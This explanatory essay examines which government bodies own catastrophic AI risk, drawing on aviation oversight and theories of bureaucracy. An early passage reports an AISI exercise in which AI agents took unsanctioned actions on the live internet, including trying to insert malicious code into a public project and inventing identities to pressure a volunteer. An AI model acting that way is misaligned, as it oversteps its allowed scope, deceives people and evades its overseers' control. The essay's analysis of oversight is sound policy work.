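# Who in government is responsible for catastrophic AI risk

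## What catastrophic AI risk is and what it means for a government body to own it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes mass death, societal breakdown or an irreversible loss of human control, whether through misuse or through the system's own behaviour. The concern is mostly about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. Definitions differ on how much harm counts as catastrophic. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) uses a much lower threshold than societal breakdown, namely deaths, injuries or material damage equal to those of a major natural disaster. The subject concerns the ministries for commerce, defence, energy, finance and science, as well as the intelligence agencies, and people disagree about whether any one of them is responsible for it as a whole.

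### How a catastrophe could come about

People could use a model to build a weapon. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with guidance from over 100 experts. The report adds that it is still hard to judge how much material barriers hold novices back. The measurements are more direct for cyber attacks. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compared two OpenAI models on attacks against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

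A second route is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) reserves the term for cases where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control.

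An incident in July 2026 shows on a small scale how loss of control might begin. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a hacking exercise 122 times on seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), in 10 of the runs agents (models acting on their own over many steps) went beyond the exercise and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a volunteer into accepting it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had deliberately left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters, and some of the prompts wrongly made the task look impossible. The agents' activity had begun three days before anyone noticed, but AISI staff ended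 all the runs within an hour of the first alert, so this was not loss of control in Gruetzemacher's sense. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) warns that using the term loosely risks "crying wolf" and increases scepticism about real loss of control.

Failures can also spread from one critical system to another without an attacker. On 13 November 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs air traffic control, stopped departures across the country for about five hours. Microsoft's email, JPMorgan Chase's banking services and United Airlines all had trouble within days. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports an engineer's comparison to a failed traffic light, where cars back up, drivers turn into side streets, and soon the whole area is at a standstill. At Microsoft an old bug coincided with heavy demand and reduced capacity,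 and the load overwhelmed the servers during recovery.

AI's role in the episode is disputed. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate intelligence committee, blamed botched software patches for the bank outages and another at the National Security Agency. AI models now find security flaws so quickly that engineers are rushing out fixes they have not fully tested. Liz Fong-Jones, the engineer with the traffic light, saw only an old kind of cascading failure. There had also been only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with a typical five. The episode is therefore weak evidence about AI, but it shows the mechanism at a level of harm far below catastrophe.

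These routes cross ministerial boundaries because ministries are organised by subject and a general-purpose model is not confined to one. For example, Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had exposed, which is a matter for bank supervisors. A Mythos model also took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise. An emergency response would involve even more ministries. In Gruetzemacher's scheme, governments contain a runaway system by cutting off the data centres, networks, factories and robots it runs on and, in the extreme, the power supply. A problem that seems to belong to a science ministry could therefore lead to an order to shut down part of the electricity grid.

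AI work is spread across government in both the United States and Britain. The Future of Life Institute's *US Federal Agencies*, a Biden-era guide by a non-profit that works on AI risk, lists AI work in the departments of Commerce, Energy, Homeland Security and State and in several independent agencies. According to the Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence*, as of October 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology led on AI policy in Britain. The prime minister's office, the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Foreign Office also had an interest, and the Ministry of Defence and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ had their own AI strategies.

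### Where a public body gets its powers

In the United States, government powers usually start with a statute. Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which works to protect power grids, networks and other essential systems, through a 2018 act, and it would take another act to abolish it. An executive order is quicker to issue but weaker. A president can use one to instruct the executive branch, but cannot impose new obligations on private companies unless a statute or the Constitution already gives him that power, and the next president can revoke the order. The US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's testing centre, rested on an order from President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the institute survived under new names, and since autumn 2026 it has been CAISSI. Executive Order 14409, which set up a review of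 frontier models before release, does not compel anyone. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced a letter in which Warner and four Senate colleagues questioned how the administration was carrying out what his office called a voluntary framework.

In Britain, Parliament passes statutes with much the same effect, but a prime minister can reorganise whole departments without a new act. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #6*, from the newsletter informationmatters, reported that in August 2026 the government dissolved the science department and split its AI functions across three centres of government.

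A government body with a legal basis still needs money to pay its staff. Congress first authorises spending and then separately appropriates the money. In December 2020 it authorised $27 million a year for three years for the FAA to recruit and keep certification experts, but made the recruitment depend on later appropriations.

A government body can delegate a function with or without giving up responsibility for it. The U.S. Code's *General requirements* (section 44701 of title 49), the statute behind the FAA's safety work, allows the FAA to transfer some oversight of American-registered aircraft to another country's aviation authority. When it does, the head of the FAA "relinquishes responsibility" for the functions transferred. The statute also allows a qualified private person to examine aircraft maintenance in place of an FAA employee, but that clause does not release the FAA from responsibility.

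The same statute shows the difference between a duty and a power. The head of the FAA "shall promote safe flight of civil aircraft" by setting minimum standards, and "may prescribe" safety standards for airlines and larger airports. "Shall" creates a duty, which an official breaks the law by ignoring, while "may" creates a power, which an official can usually leave unused. The section descends from a 1958 act, which stated explicitly that the agency's head "is empowered" to do the work and that it is "his duty". Congress dropped those words as surplus when it restated the law in 1994.

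Advising a company is also different from having the power to stop it. Section 44709 of the same title lets the FAA suspend or revoke a certificate, and an airline without its certificate cannot lawfully carry passengers. AISI can tell a company that its model is dangerous, and may well persuade it, but the company decides what to do.

### Five tests of ownership, tried on aviation

A government can know about a risk for years without anyone owning it. According to Digital Forensics Magazine (2026), British officials had long recognised the danger to the state's own computer security, but too often nobody owned it, funded it or acted on it when doing so conflicted with delivering services. A risk owner, as the term is used here, passes five tests.

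- Duty: a law or an executive instruction requires the body to manage the risk.
- Authority: the body can compel others, for example to hand over information or to stop a release.
- Money: it has the funds and the staff to do the work.
- Information: it learns what it needs to know in time, and does not depend on goodwill to learn it.
- Answerability: when it fails, identifiable people have to explain the failure and face consequences.

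Aviation safety in the United States comes close to passing every test. The FAA's duty is explicit, and Congress added that the agency must carry it out in the way that "best tends to reduce or eliminate" accidents. Its authority is also broad. Section 40113(a) lets the agency investigate, make regulations and issue orders, and it can enforce those orders through its power over certificates.

The FAA has strong access to safety information because manufacturers cannot lawfully keep their safety problems private, but it took a disaster to bring this about. The FAA had left much of the certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In December 2020, Congress passed an act telling the FAA to write a rule that requires manufacturers to run confidential systems for employees to report hazards, and to send the agency a summary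 at least twice a year. The act also required the FAA to plan continuous inspections and audits.

The FAA's funding is less secure because it depends on Congress. The 2020 act ordered a review of whether FAA staff had the expertise to understand new technologies, which suggests that lawmakers had doubts. After the November 2026 ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called on Congress to fund an upgrade of the air traffic control system, CBS News reported in *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026).

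That ground stop is also a test of answerability. It began with an update to the FAA's own network, so the FAA was both the regulator and the operator that had failed. By the next day Duffy was explaining the failure in public and pointing to the work of a contractor, L3Harris (Berger and Rose, 2026, *FAA blames Friday's ground stop on 'equipment issue' during telecoms network upgrade*). He passed on some of the blame, but it was clear whose job it was to explain. Answerability is firmer for crashes, because a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates them and the FAA does not judge its own failures.

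The other outages that week went differently. The Secretary of Homeland Security suggested that AI systems able to write and change code might be contributing, Warner's office blamed patches, and JPMorgan Chase cited an internal bug. No official took responsibility for the pattern as a whole. There may have been no pattern, as several of Walker's experts thought, but it was not clear whose job it was to find out.

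Aviation shows that one agency can hold nearly everything the tests require. But it is a favourable case, because an aircraft is a distinct product with a narrow use, and regulators approve its design before it carries passengers. It is less clear whether the same arrangement would suit a technology used in every sector.

### Four conditions that resemble one another

People who complain that nobody is in charge of AI risk may have any of four situations in mind.

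Sometimes no government body has the duty, which is called a mandate gap. Proving a gap requires checking a law's catch-all clauses as well as the duties it lists. An earlier text of section 44701 listed the design, construction and performance of aircraft among the things the FAA must set standards for, but did not mention cybersecurity. The U.S. Code's *General requirements* as they stood in March 2026 include it. However, the older text already required the FAA to set standards for other practices it found necessary for safety, so the agency arguably had the duty before Congress added cybersecurity.

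Responsibility is diffuse when so many bodies share a duty that none can answer for the outcome. Britain was close to this in 2023. The financial, competition and data protection regulators and the health service were each issuing guidance or studying AI within their own fields. The Institute for Government could not yet tell whether the government's planned central functions would amount to a unit with enough skill and standing to coordinate them.

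A body may instead have the duty without the power. AISI is meant to find dangerous behaviour in frontier models, but it gets access to them under voluntary agreements, according to Shepparton News, and a company could end its agreement. A body that lacks staff or money has much the same problem. CISA's statute is still in force, but the Trump administration has removed nearly a third of the agency's workforce since January 2025, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

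A body may also have both the duty and the power to protect safety, but have a second mission that conflicts with it. The U.S. Department of Transportation says the FAA "regulates and encourages" the commercial space industry, so the officials who license a launch also have reason to want more launches. This conflict does not prove that they neglect safety, but it means an official can do so while doing another part of the job well.

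The remedies differ, and some conflict. Creating a new agency helps when no one is responsible for the risk, but makes matters worse when six bodies already share responsibility. Naming a lead achieves little if the lead cannot compel others to act, and a body with competing aims may use new powers for the wrong one.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Statutes and orders are the best evidence of a government body's formal duties and powers, but they are poor evidence of how it behaves. For example, CAISSI is on paper an independent division of the Commerce Department, but in November 2026 the Associated Press learned that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

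Budgets and staff numbers show what a body could do, provided the budget figures are for money it received. The Future of Life Institute's guide lists $82.7 million for the US AI Safety Institute in the 2025 budget request, which is what the administration wanted, and no enacted figure for 2023. Statements by politicians need similar care. Warner belongs to the opposition party and has reason to describe cuts in the worst light, though staffing records can settle a claim about the size of a workforce.

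Case studies come closest to showing how officials behave, because they follow what officials did when they had to make a decision. But each covers only one episode. Duffy's quick appearance in November 2026 shows that one secretary answered for one failure, in a field where the lines of responsibility were already clear. The available cases also skew toward failures, because reporters and committees write those up and leave competent oversight unrecorded. A pattern that recurs across different agencies and years is stronger evidence than any single episode. Earlier catastrophic risks, such as pandemics or nuclear accidents, can extend the range of years somewhat, but using them means comparing unlike technologies.

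## Theories that predict a risk without an owner

Scholars of government have several explanations for why officials leave a known problem alone. These explanations come from work on subjects such as crime, forests and floods, so applying them to AI is an extrapolation. Some are about officials, who may turn work away, wait for another agency to act, or arrange matters so that they won't be responsible for a failure. Others are about voters, who may give politicians little reason to demand better from officials.

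### Agencies that avoid work outside their core mission

Wilson's *Bureaucracy* (1989) drew on studies of the military, the CIA, the Forest Service, the public schools and many other American bodies. He argued that each agency builds its culture around its critical tasks, roughly the work its front-line staff must do well for the agency to succeed. Staff then judge new work by how well it fits that culture.

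According to The Regulatory Review's account of the book, executives guard their agency's turf, try to preserve its autonomy and struggle to secure resources. An unfamiliar task puts all of this at risk because it needs people with other skills, competes with the core work for money and attracts new critics. Executives will often refuse such a task if they can, and otherwise may accept it on paper but give it little attention.

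The FBI, for example, historically concentrated on bank robberies and kidnappings, which hurt its work on drug distribution and other organised crime. Biber (2009), retelling Wilson's account in *Too Many Things to Do*, writes that robberies and kidnappings were easier to investigate and prosecute, while organised crime cases carried a risk of scandal and corruption. This could happen even if everyone agreed that organised crime was serious.

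The mechanism requires an agency with a settled core mission, a new task foreign to that mission, and executives with some freedom to refuse it. It therefore applies poorly to a body like AISI, whose core task is testing frontier models, and much better to a bank supervisor or medicines regulator that has to decide whether loss of control is part of its job. Executives also have more room to refuse a vague duty than an explicit one. A wish for autonomy can also lead executives to expand their turf instead of refusing new tasks, an effect emphasised in rival theories.

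A narrow focus may help an agency do its job well, but Lee (2019) found significant drawbacks in both ways of running this "core mission model". If the agency ranks its own duties, the model encourages selective attention. If Congress assigns each new problem to a new or existing agency, the problem goes unaddressed until Congress notices it and passes a law.

### Goals that are hard to measure

Executives may also neglect a duty they have fully accepted. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) gave the standard economic explanation. Its opening example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and sacrifice curiosity and creative thinking, which the test did not measure.

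The model has a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it. A simplified version has two tasks. The agent gives attention t₁ to the first and t₂ to the second, at a personal cost C(t₁ + t₂) that depends only on the total. The principal pays α₁ for each unit of measured performance on the first task and α₂ on the second. Leaving out uncertainty, the agent chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximise

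α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂).

An extra hour of work is equally burdensome to the agent on either task, so the agent spends it on the task with the higher reward. The agent attends to both only if the two rewards, α₁ and α₂, are equal. If nobody can measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and any positive reward for the first leads the agent to neglect the second entirely. The full model adds noisy measurements and an agent who dislikes risk, which makes large rewards for a poorly measured task expensive.

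Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can be better than rewarding the part of a job that can be measured. They also found that when the principal in their model divides many small tasks between two agents, each task should be the responsibility of just one of them. They believed this was the first formal derivation of that principle in the literature on incentives. The easily measured tasks, they found, should go to one agent and the rest to the other.

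Civil servants rarely earn bonuses, so the model needs some adjustment for government. Biber points out that Congress can still reward an agency with a larger budget or a wider jurisdiction, and punish it with cuts and unpleasant hearings. He predicts that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure if pursuing it makes the agency's more measurable goals harder to achieve. This can happen without industry capture or lazy staff. It can happen even when officials share Congress's aims, so long as Congress cannot be sure that they do and has to judge them by results.

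An agency could in principle avoid this problem by finding better measurements, but Biber gives several reasons why it may not. Some goals, such as the quality of a wilderness, are subjective, and others are very expensive to measure. In the mid-1980s one researcher estimated that tracking yearly changes in one major bird species in one national forest could cost more than $1 million a year. Because agencies cannot compete on pay, they also recruit people who believe in a particular mission, and those people may have little interest in measuring anything else.

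Biber's main case is the U.S. Forest Service, which Congress set up around the start of the twentieth century to protect watersheds and produce timber. Congress added wildlife, recreation and other goals in 1960, and more explicit environmental requirements in 1976. The Service nevertheless kept increasing timber production through the late 1970s and the 1980s. Biologists warned in the 1970s that logging threatened the spotted owl and other species of old forests, but the Service was slow even to compile information about them. But Biber acknowledges that congressional committees and President Reagan were pressing for more timber at the time. The case therefore cannot separate the effect of poor measurement from the effect of political pressure.

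Catastrophic AI risk seems to meet both of Biber's conditions. A ministry that promotes AI can count investment and new data centres, but it cannot count the catastrophes it prevented, and delaying a dangerous model would reduce the growth it can count. Officials can still track some indicators of the risk, such as success rates on hacking tests, but they depend on companies for much of the relevant information.

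*Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) provides broader evidence that extra duties do harm. It covered a wide range of US federal agencies and found that those balancing more programmes performed worse. The main reason was conflict between programmes, not workload. Agencies with more programmes were more likely to be forced into conflicting stances towards the same people or firms.

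Conflicting missions may not always need separate agencies. *Clarity or collaboration* (2017) used a formal model to examine the reorganisations that followed the Gulf oil spill and the US housing crash, when policymakers tried to give each agency a sharper focus. In the model, competing missions cause damage, but one organisation can still do better than two if the underlying work needs coordination. The staff who understand how to build a frontier AI model may be the same people a government needs to judge the model's dangers, which is a reason to keep promotion and safety closer together than Biber's theory alone would suggest.

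### Agencies that wait for one another

The theories so far explain why one agency might neglect a risk, but not why another fails to pick it up. In 2003 the legal scholar William Buzbee offered an explanation he called the regulatory commons. He adapted the tragedy of the commons, in which herders overuse a pasture that none of them owns, to argue that regulators underuse an opportunity to regulate when none of them owns it.

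His argument starts with a social problem that many regulators could partly address but none is clearly in charge of. A regulator that takes it on spends time and political capital but has a weak claim to the credit. It also cannot control the other regulators, whose actions may make its rules ineffective. It is unlikely to be blamed for the status quo, because no one considers the problem its responsibility. Each regulator therefore does better by spending its effort elsewhere, and the problem goes unaddressed even if all of them consider it serious.

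Buzbee's theory conflicts with a well-known body of work predicting that governments will regulate too much, but both could be right about different problems. His mechanism depends on authority being dispersed and on uncertainty about who can claim credit, so it loses its force when one regulator clearly has primary authority.

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a game with a similar structure. Suppose N agencies each decide, without knowing what the others will do, whether to deal with a problem. An agency that acts loses c. If at least one agency acts, all of them receive a benefit b, which is larger than c. If none acts, they all receive nothing.

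An agency does best to act if it expects the others to do nothing, and to do nothing if it expects another to act. The game has stable outcomes in which exactly one agency acts and the rest rely on it, but the agencies are identical, so nothing in the game determines which one acts. The remaining possibility is that they all behave alike, each doing nothing with some probability q.

An agency that acts is certain to receive b − c. An agency that holds back receives b unless all N − 1 others hold back too, so its expected payoff is b(1 − q^(N−1)). Agencies will only mix between the two choices if they are equally good, which requires

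b − c = b(1 − q^(N−1)), and therefore q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all N agencies hold back is q multiplied by itself N times:

q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1)).

| Number of agencies | Chance that a given agency acts, if c/b = 0.2 | Chance that none acts, if c/b = 0.2 | Chance that none acts, if c/b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% | 72% |
| 6 | 28% | 14.5% | 77% |
| Very many | close to 0% | close to 20% | close to 80% |

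Adding agencies makes inaction more likely, because each one relies more on the others, and this outweighs the benefit of having more agencies that could act. *Let George Do It* states the same result for the game in general. A single agency always acts, because it gains more from acting than it loses.

The last column shows that the cost of acting matters more than the number of agencies. When the cost is a fifth of the benefit, going from two agencies to six adds about 10 percentage points to the chance that no agency acts, while raising the cost to four fifths of the benefit adds 60 points or more. The benefit here is the agency's own, such as credit or a better-protected sector, not society's. If officials count only a small part of the public benefit, c may exceed b, and then even a sole agency would not act.

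The game also shows the value of assigning an owner. In the mixed equilibrium, acting and not acting are equally good, so every agency expects b − c, or 0.8b when the cost is a fifth of the benefit. If someone orders one of six agencies to act, that agency still gets 0.8b, while the payoff for the other five rises to b, making the average about 0.97b.

Most of the game's assumptions don't hold for real agencies. The game has no superior, whereas a president or prime minister can give that order. Officials can telephone one another, agree on a lead, or wait to see who moves and step in later. Running another test is also less work for an agency that already employs people who can test models than for a finance ministry, which makes that agency the obvious volunteer. These differences should make inaction rarer than the formula predicts.

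Other departures from the game's assumptions could make unowned risks more common. The game assumes that one volunteer is enough, but stopping a release may take one agency's technical knowledge and another's authority. It also assumes that everyone sees the problem. If each agency knows about only its own part, none may realise that a volunteer is needed.

Evidence from people playing such games is mixed. They tend to volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts, and Peña, Heifetz and Nöldeke cite empirical studies in which larger groups did better at providing shared benefits. The percentages in the table are therefore best read as an illustration of the incentive, not as estimates for any government.

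### Many hands and the avoidance of blame

Fear of blame could overcome this incentive to wait if officials expected to answer for doing nothing. They may not expect to, because of what Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, called the problem of many hands. Many officials contribute in different ways to most decisions of a modern state, so it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result.

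Suppose a government learns of a dangerous model and does nothing before it causes harm. A tester reported a worrying result with caveats, a manager shortened the report, a lawyer doubted that the department had the power to intervene, and a minister saw one line about it in a long briefing. Each of them can defend their own part, even though the outcome was unacceptable.

Thompson criticised the two usual ways of dealing with this. Hierarchical responsibility blames whoever is at the top, even if that person had little to do with the decision. Collective responsibility blames the whole group, which can leave no individual with anything particular to answer for. He preferred to judge each official by whether their acts or omissions helped cause the outcome and whether they acted freely and knowingly. The manager in the example would then answer for shortening the report, whatever the minister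 did.

Braham and van Hees (2009) argue in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* that philosophers have been too quick to conclude that, in some cases, no individual can be responsible even in principle. In other work, they distinguish a responsibility void, where no individual is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, where different people are responsible for different features of it. Responsibility in the dangerous-model example looks fragmented. With good records and enough time, an inquiry could establish who was responsible for what, but officials deciding whether to act may reasonably doubt that such an inquiry will ever reach them.

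Thompson's problem arises even if everyone behaves honestly, but politicians may also create it on purpose. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that politicians care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size. Such a politician will keep a risky issue off the agenda if possible and otherwise pass it to someone else. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood grouped methods of avoiding blame into three kinds. Officials can manage how events look, choose policies and procedures that are easy to defend, or arrange formal responsibility so that others get the blame.

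Hood's last method is the one that could leave a risk without an owner. Ministers can delegate a task to an arm's-length body, share it among partners, or reorganise so often that nobody in post answers for earlier decisions. These arrangements can suit a minister who fears blame without being made for that reason. Delegating to experts is often sensible, and governments reorganise for many reasons, so Britain's break-up of its science department in August 2026, which moved responsibility for AI, does not prove that ministers were avoiding blame.

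Blame avoidance can also give a risk an owner, because a minister who wants to shift blame needs someone to shift it to and may create a named agency for that purpose. The theory predicts a gap where the minister can leave the task vague without being penalised, or where the agency gets the responsibility but not the powers to carry it out. After a conspicuous disaster, doing nothing becomes the choice that attracts blame.

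### Voters who reward relief but not preparation

Politicians could override all of these tendencies by ordering an agency to take charge and funding it. Their incentive to do so depends partly on voters, and the best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined election results, disaster damage and federal spending for American counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

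They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and planning for earthquakes. They then estimated how each kind of spending over the three years before an election affected the vote for the president's party. To do this, they compared changes in spending in a county with changes in its vote, accounting for permanent differences between counties, nationwide swings in each election, disaster damage and the party's previous vote in the county.

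Disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party. An increase from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one vote for every $27,000. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on votes, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 of it prevented more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 over the long run. The long-run figure is an average, and the next project might prevent less, but the return could fall a long way before the spending stopped being worthwhile.

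The government's spending largely fit those incentives. Between 1985 and 2004 it spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. In the years before the 1988 election it spent 28 cents on preparedness for each dollar of relief. By 2004 this had fallen to 5 cents, or about 1 cent excluding a firefighting programme that was mostly about terrorism.

Simple short-sightedness does not seem to explain the result. Voters responded about as much to spending over three years as to spending in the year before the election, and they ignored preparedness projects even when a president began and finished them within one term. The kind of benefit mattered more, since voters rewarded relief that went directly to individuals but gave no measurable credit for collective relief such as clearing debris. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the data provide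 little evidence on whether voters would reward preparedness money paid directly to them. Preventing an AI catastrophe is an even more collective benefit than a levee, which protects a particular area.

Exceptions tend to follow a shock. The United States invested heavily in airport security after the September 2001 attacks, and passengers could see it every time they flew. In 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, 64% of Californian voters approved a measure with $4.1 billion for flood control, including many who lived far from the levees. A shock's effect on priorities may not last. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and other flood defences among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, when a survey asked a slightly different question, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their top concern.

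Katrina also shows that relief spending does not always win voters back. The federal government delivered more than $94.8 billion in relief to the Gulf Coast, but the president's party still suffered heavy losses in 2006 and 2008. Healy and Malhotra suggest that voters remembered the coverage of the mishandled early response.

Voters may not be so indifferent to preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a more recent study from 2022, reports that voters are more interested in funding preparedness than legislators assume. This could be consistent with the election results, because people can support a policy without changing their vote over it. But if legislators underestimate this support, they have even less reason to ask who is preparing, and better information about public opinion might change that.

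The finding may not apply to AI. Floods and storms recur, so voters have many chances to compare how governments handle them, but there has been no AI catastrophe to compare. Some voters may also care about AI for other reasons, such as jobs or electricity bills, and press politicians for action unrelated to preparedness.

### What these theories predict for AI

Applied to AI, the theories predict that laws and executive orders will not make anyone responsible for the risk as a whole. They may assign many duties that each cover a sector or a type of misuse. Loss of control is the most likely omission because it resembles no existing agency's core work. It would be strong evidence against the prediction if a named official had an explicit duty to manage catastrophic AI risk and powers over other departments.

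Wilson's theory also suggests that agencies will read their mandates narrowly. If a general clause could cover frontier models but does not mention them, officials would treat AI as a matter of keeping banks or medical devices safe and leave the model itself to others. Agencies that interpreted existing powers broadly to regulate a dangerous model would be evidence against the theory.

These theories predict small budgets for managing the risk. But a new body may have little money simply because it is new, so it is more informative to compare what a department spends on preventing catastrophe with what it spends on promoting AI, and to see which of the two it protects when money is short.

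Finally, these theories predict that governments will act mainly after a shock and lose interest if nothing further happens. Britain founded what is now AISI in 2023, before any AI catastrophe, which counts against the strictest version of this prediction. A weaker version would allow for early, inexpensive steps, such as testing and advice, but predict that governments will not adopt powers to compel companies until there is visible harm.

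Officials who thought a catastrophe very unlikely would also assign no duty and spend little, so much of the evidence for these theories fits that explanation too. The theories gain support mainly where officials describe the danger as serious, in public or in their own risk assessments, and still make no one responsible for it.

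## Theories that predict overlap, competition or central control instead

Other theories predict instead that agencies will compete to oversee AI risk as the field grows, or that a president or prime minister will take charge of it. Some scholars also doubt that having several agencies work on one problem is a defect.

### Agencies that want larger budgets

William Niskanen, an economist and former US Defense Department analyst, built the best-known theory of this kind. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that officials try to maximise their bureau's total budget. He argued that almost everything an official might want grows with the budget, including salary, reputation, power and ease of management. He thought this held even for officials who care little about money and want to make changes in the public interest. He expanded the theory into a book, *Bureaucracy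 and Representative Government*, in 1971.

A bureau in his model does not sell its work by the unit. It offers the legislature a whole programme for a lump sum, to take or leave. In his numerical example, the Qth unit of output is worth 200 − Q, so a programme of size Q has a total value of 200Q − Q²/2. The least it can cost is 75Q + Q²/4. The largest programme the bureau can finance is the one where value and cost are equal:

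200Q − Q²/2 = 75Q + Q²/4, which gives Q ≈ 167.

Competing firms under the same conditions would produce 100 units, while the bureau produces 167. At that level, one more unit is worth 33 but costs 158. The bureau covers such losses with the surplus from its early units, which are worth far more than they cost. It may therefore produce too much even if it produces everything efficiently.

Applied to AI, Niskanen's theory predicts that agencies will rush to offer whatever work the legislature values. He also expected bureaus to hold off rivals through persuasion, mergers and restrictions on new bureaus, so agencies could end up competing for sole responsibility for AI. He wanted more competition, with legislatures moving work between bureaus according to their performance.

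However, a bureau can only expand what the legislature will pay for. If voters reward disaster relief and ignore preparation, legislators may put little value on preventing a catastrophe, and agencies would expand their other AI work instead. Niskanen also changed his mind about what officials want. According to Weimer (2013), in *The Synergy of Practice and Theory*, his 1975 revision had officials seeking a surplus over their costs, which they cannot keep as income and so take in other forms, such as an easier job. An official who wants an easier job has a reason to refuse difficult work, which is close to what Wilson predicted.

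The evidence for the original theory is weak. *Budget-Maximizing Governmental Agencies* (1981) derived predictions from it about the demand for public services and for public employees, and existing research supported neither set. Weimer describes the later record as mixed. Gersen (2011), in *Designing Agencies*, agrees, and adds that agencies do not seem to systematically seek wider jurisdiction. For example, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) denied for many years that it could regulate tobacco as a drug, then reversed its position. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) insisted it had no power over greenhouse gases until the Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that it did.

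### Agencies that build a reputation

Some agencies do expand, and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter tried to explain which ones in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001). He called an agency autonomous when its officials act as they wish and politicians defer to them despite preferring something else.

His opening case is Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the US Department of Agriculture. In 1905 Pinchot got Congress to transfer the national forest reserves from the Interior Department to his own, although the Speaker of the House opposed it. He had convinced much of the press that his bureau had unmatched expertise in forestry, and had assembled supporters with little else in common, including women's clubs, the Sierra Club and western ranchers. Once in charge, he imposed fees on loggers, miners and ranchers that Congress had not envisioned when it passed the 1905 act.

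Carpenter argued that an autonomous agency needs a reputation for doing something no other body can do, and support from more than one party or interest. Formal authority was not enough. The Interior Department controlled vast public lands and distributed billions of dollars in pensions, but he judged it perhaps the weakest agency of its time.

If Carpenter is right, a body with a limited mandate could become responsible for AI risk by being the recognised expert. AISI's skill in testing models might matter more than its lack of legal powers, since Pinchot's reputation came before the statute. But an agency that gains responsibility for a field may not look after all of it. Pinchot's bureau became the Forest Service, which Biber later criticised for neglecting wildlife in favour of timber.

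Reputation can also draw an agency towards a new technology. *Organizational reputation and jurisdictional claims* (Maor, 2010) examines how the FDA came to claim authority over gene therapy, complex laboratory tests, human tissue transplants and human cloning. It found that a claim was most likely when new information showed that the harm might be serious, when a rival regulator tried to establish its own authority, or when a rival failed to do so despite being officially required to. This suggests that warnings about AI could prompt an agency to claim authority over it. However, all four cases involve the FDA, and each technology resembled medical products the agency already regulated.

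### Leaders who take over prominent issues

Presidents have their own reason to take over a problem. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi 2012) points out that the public blames the president when agencies seem uncoordinated, and few people will accept that he has limited control over them. He can respond by setting up White House councils and task forces or by reviewing the agencies' rules. A British prime minister has a similar incentive and fewer legal obstacles.

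On this view, the leader's office would take responsibility for AI risk once the risk became prominent enough. The office would have authority, and everyone would know whom to blame, but its information would be weaker. Gersen warns against confusing centralisation with coordination, because a president depends on agencies for information and their heads may slant it towards the outcome they prefer. The resulting decision could be better or worse than what the agencies would have decided on their own. A leader's attention is also limited, so central control may last only while concern about AI risk is high.

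### The case for duplication

Competition could leave several agencies doing the same work, which reformers usually treat as waste. The political scientist Martin Landau defended duplication in 1969. He began with a flight on which the pilot had used other features of the aircraft to compensate for a rudder problem, and argued that an airliner is reliable because it is "a very redundant system". He extended the point to government. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), he wrote that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error.

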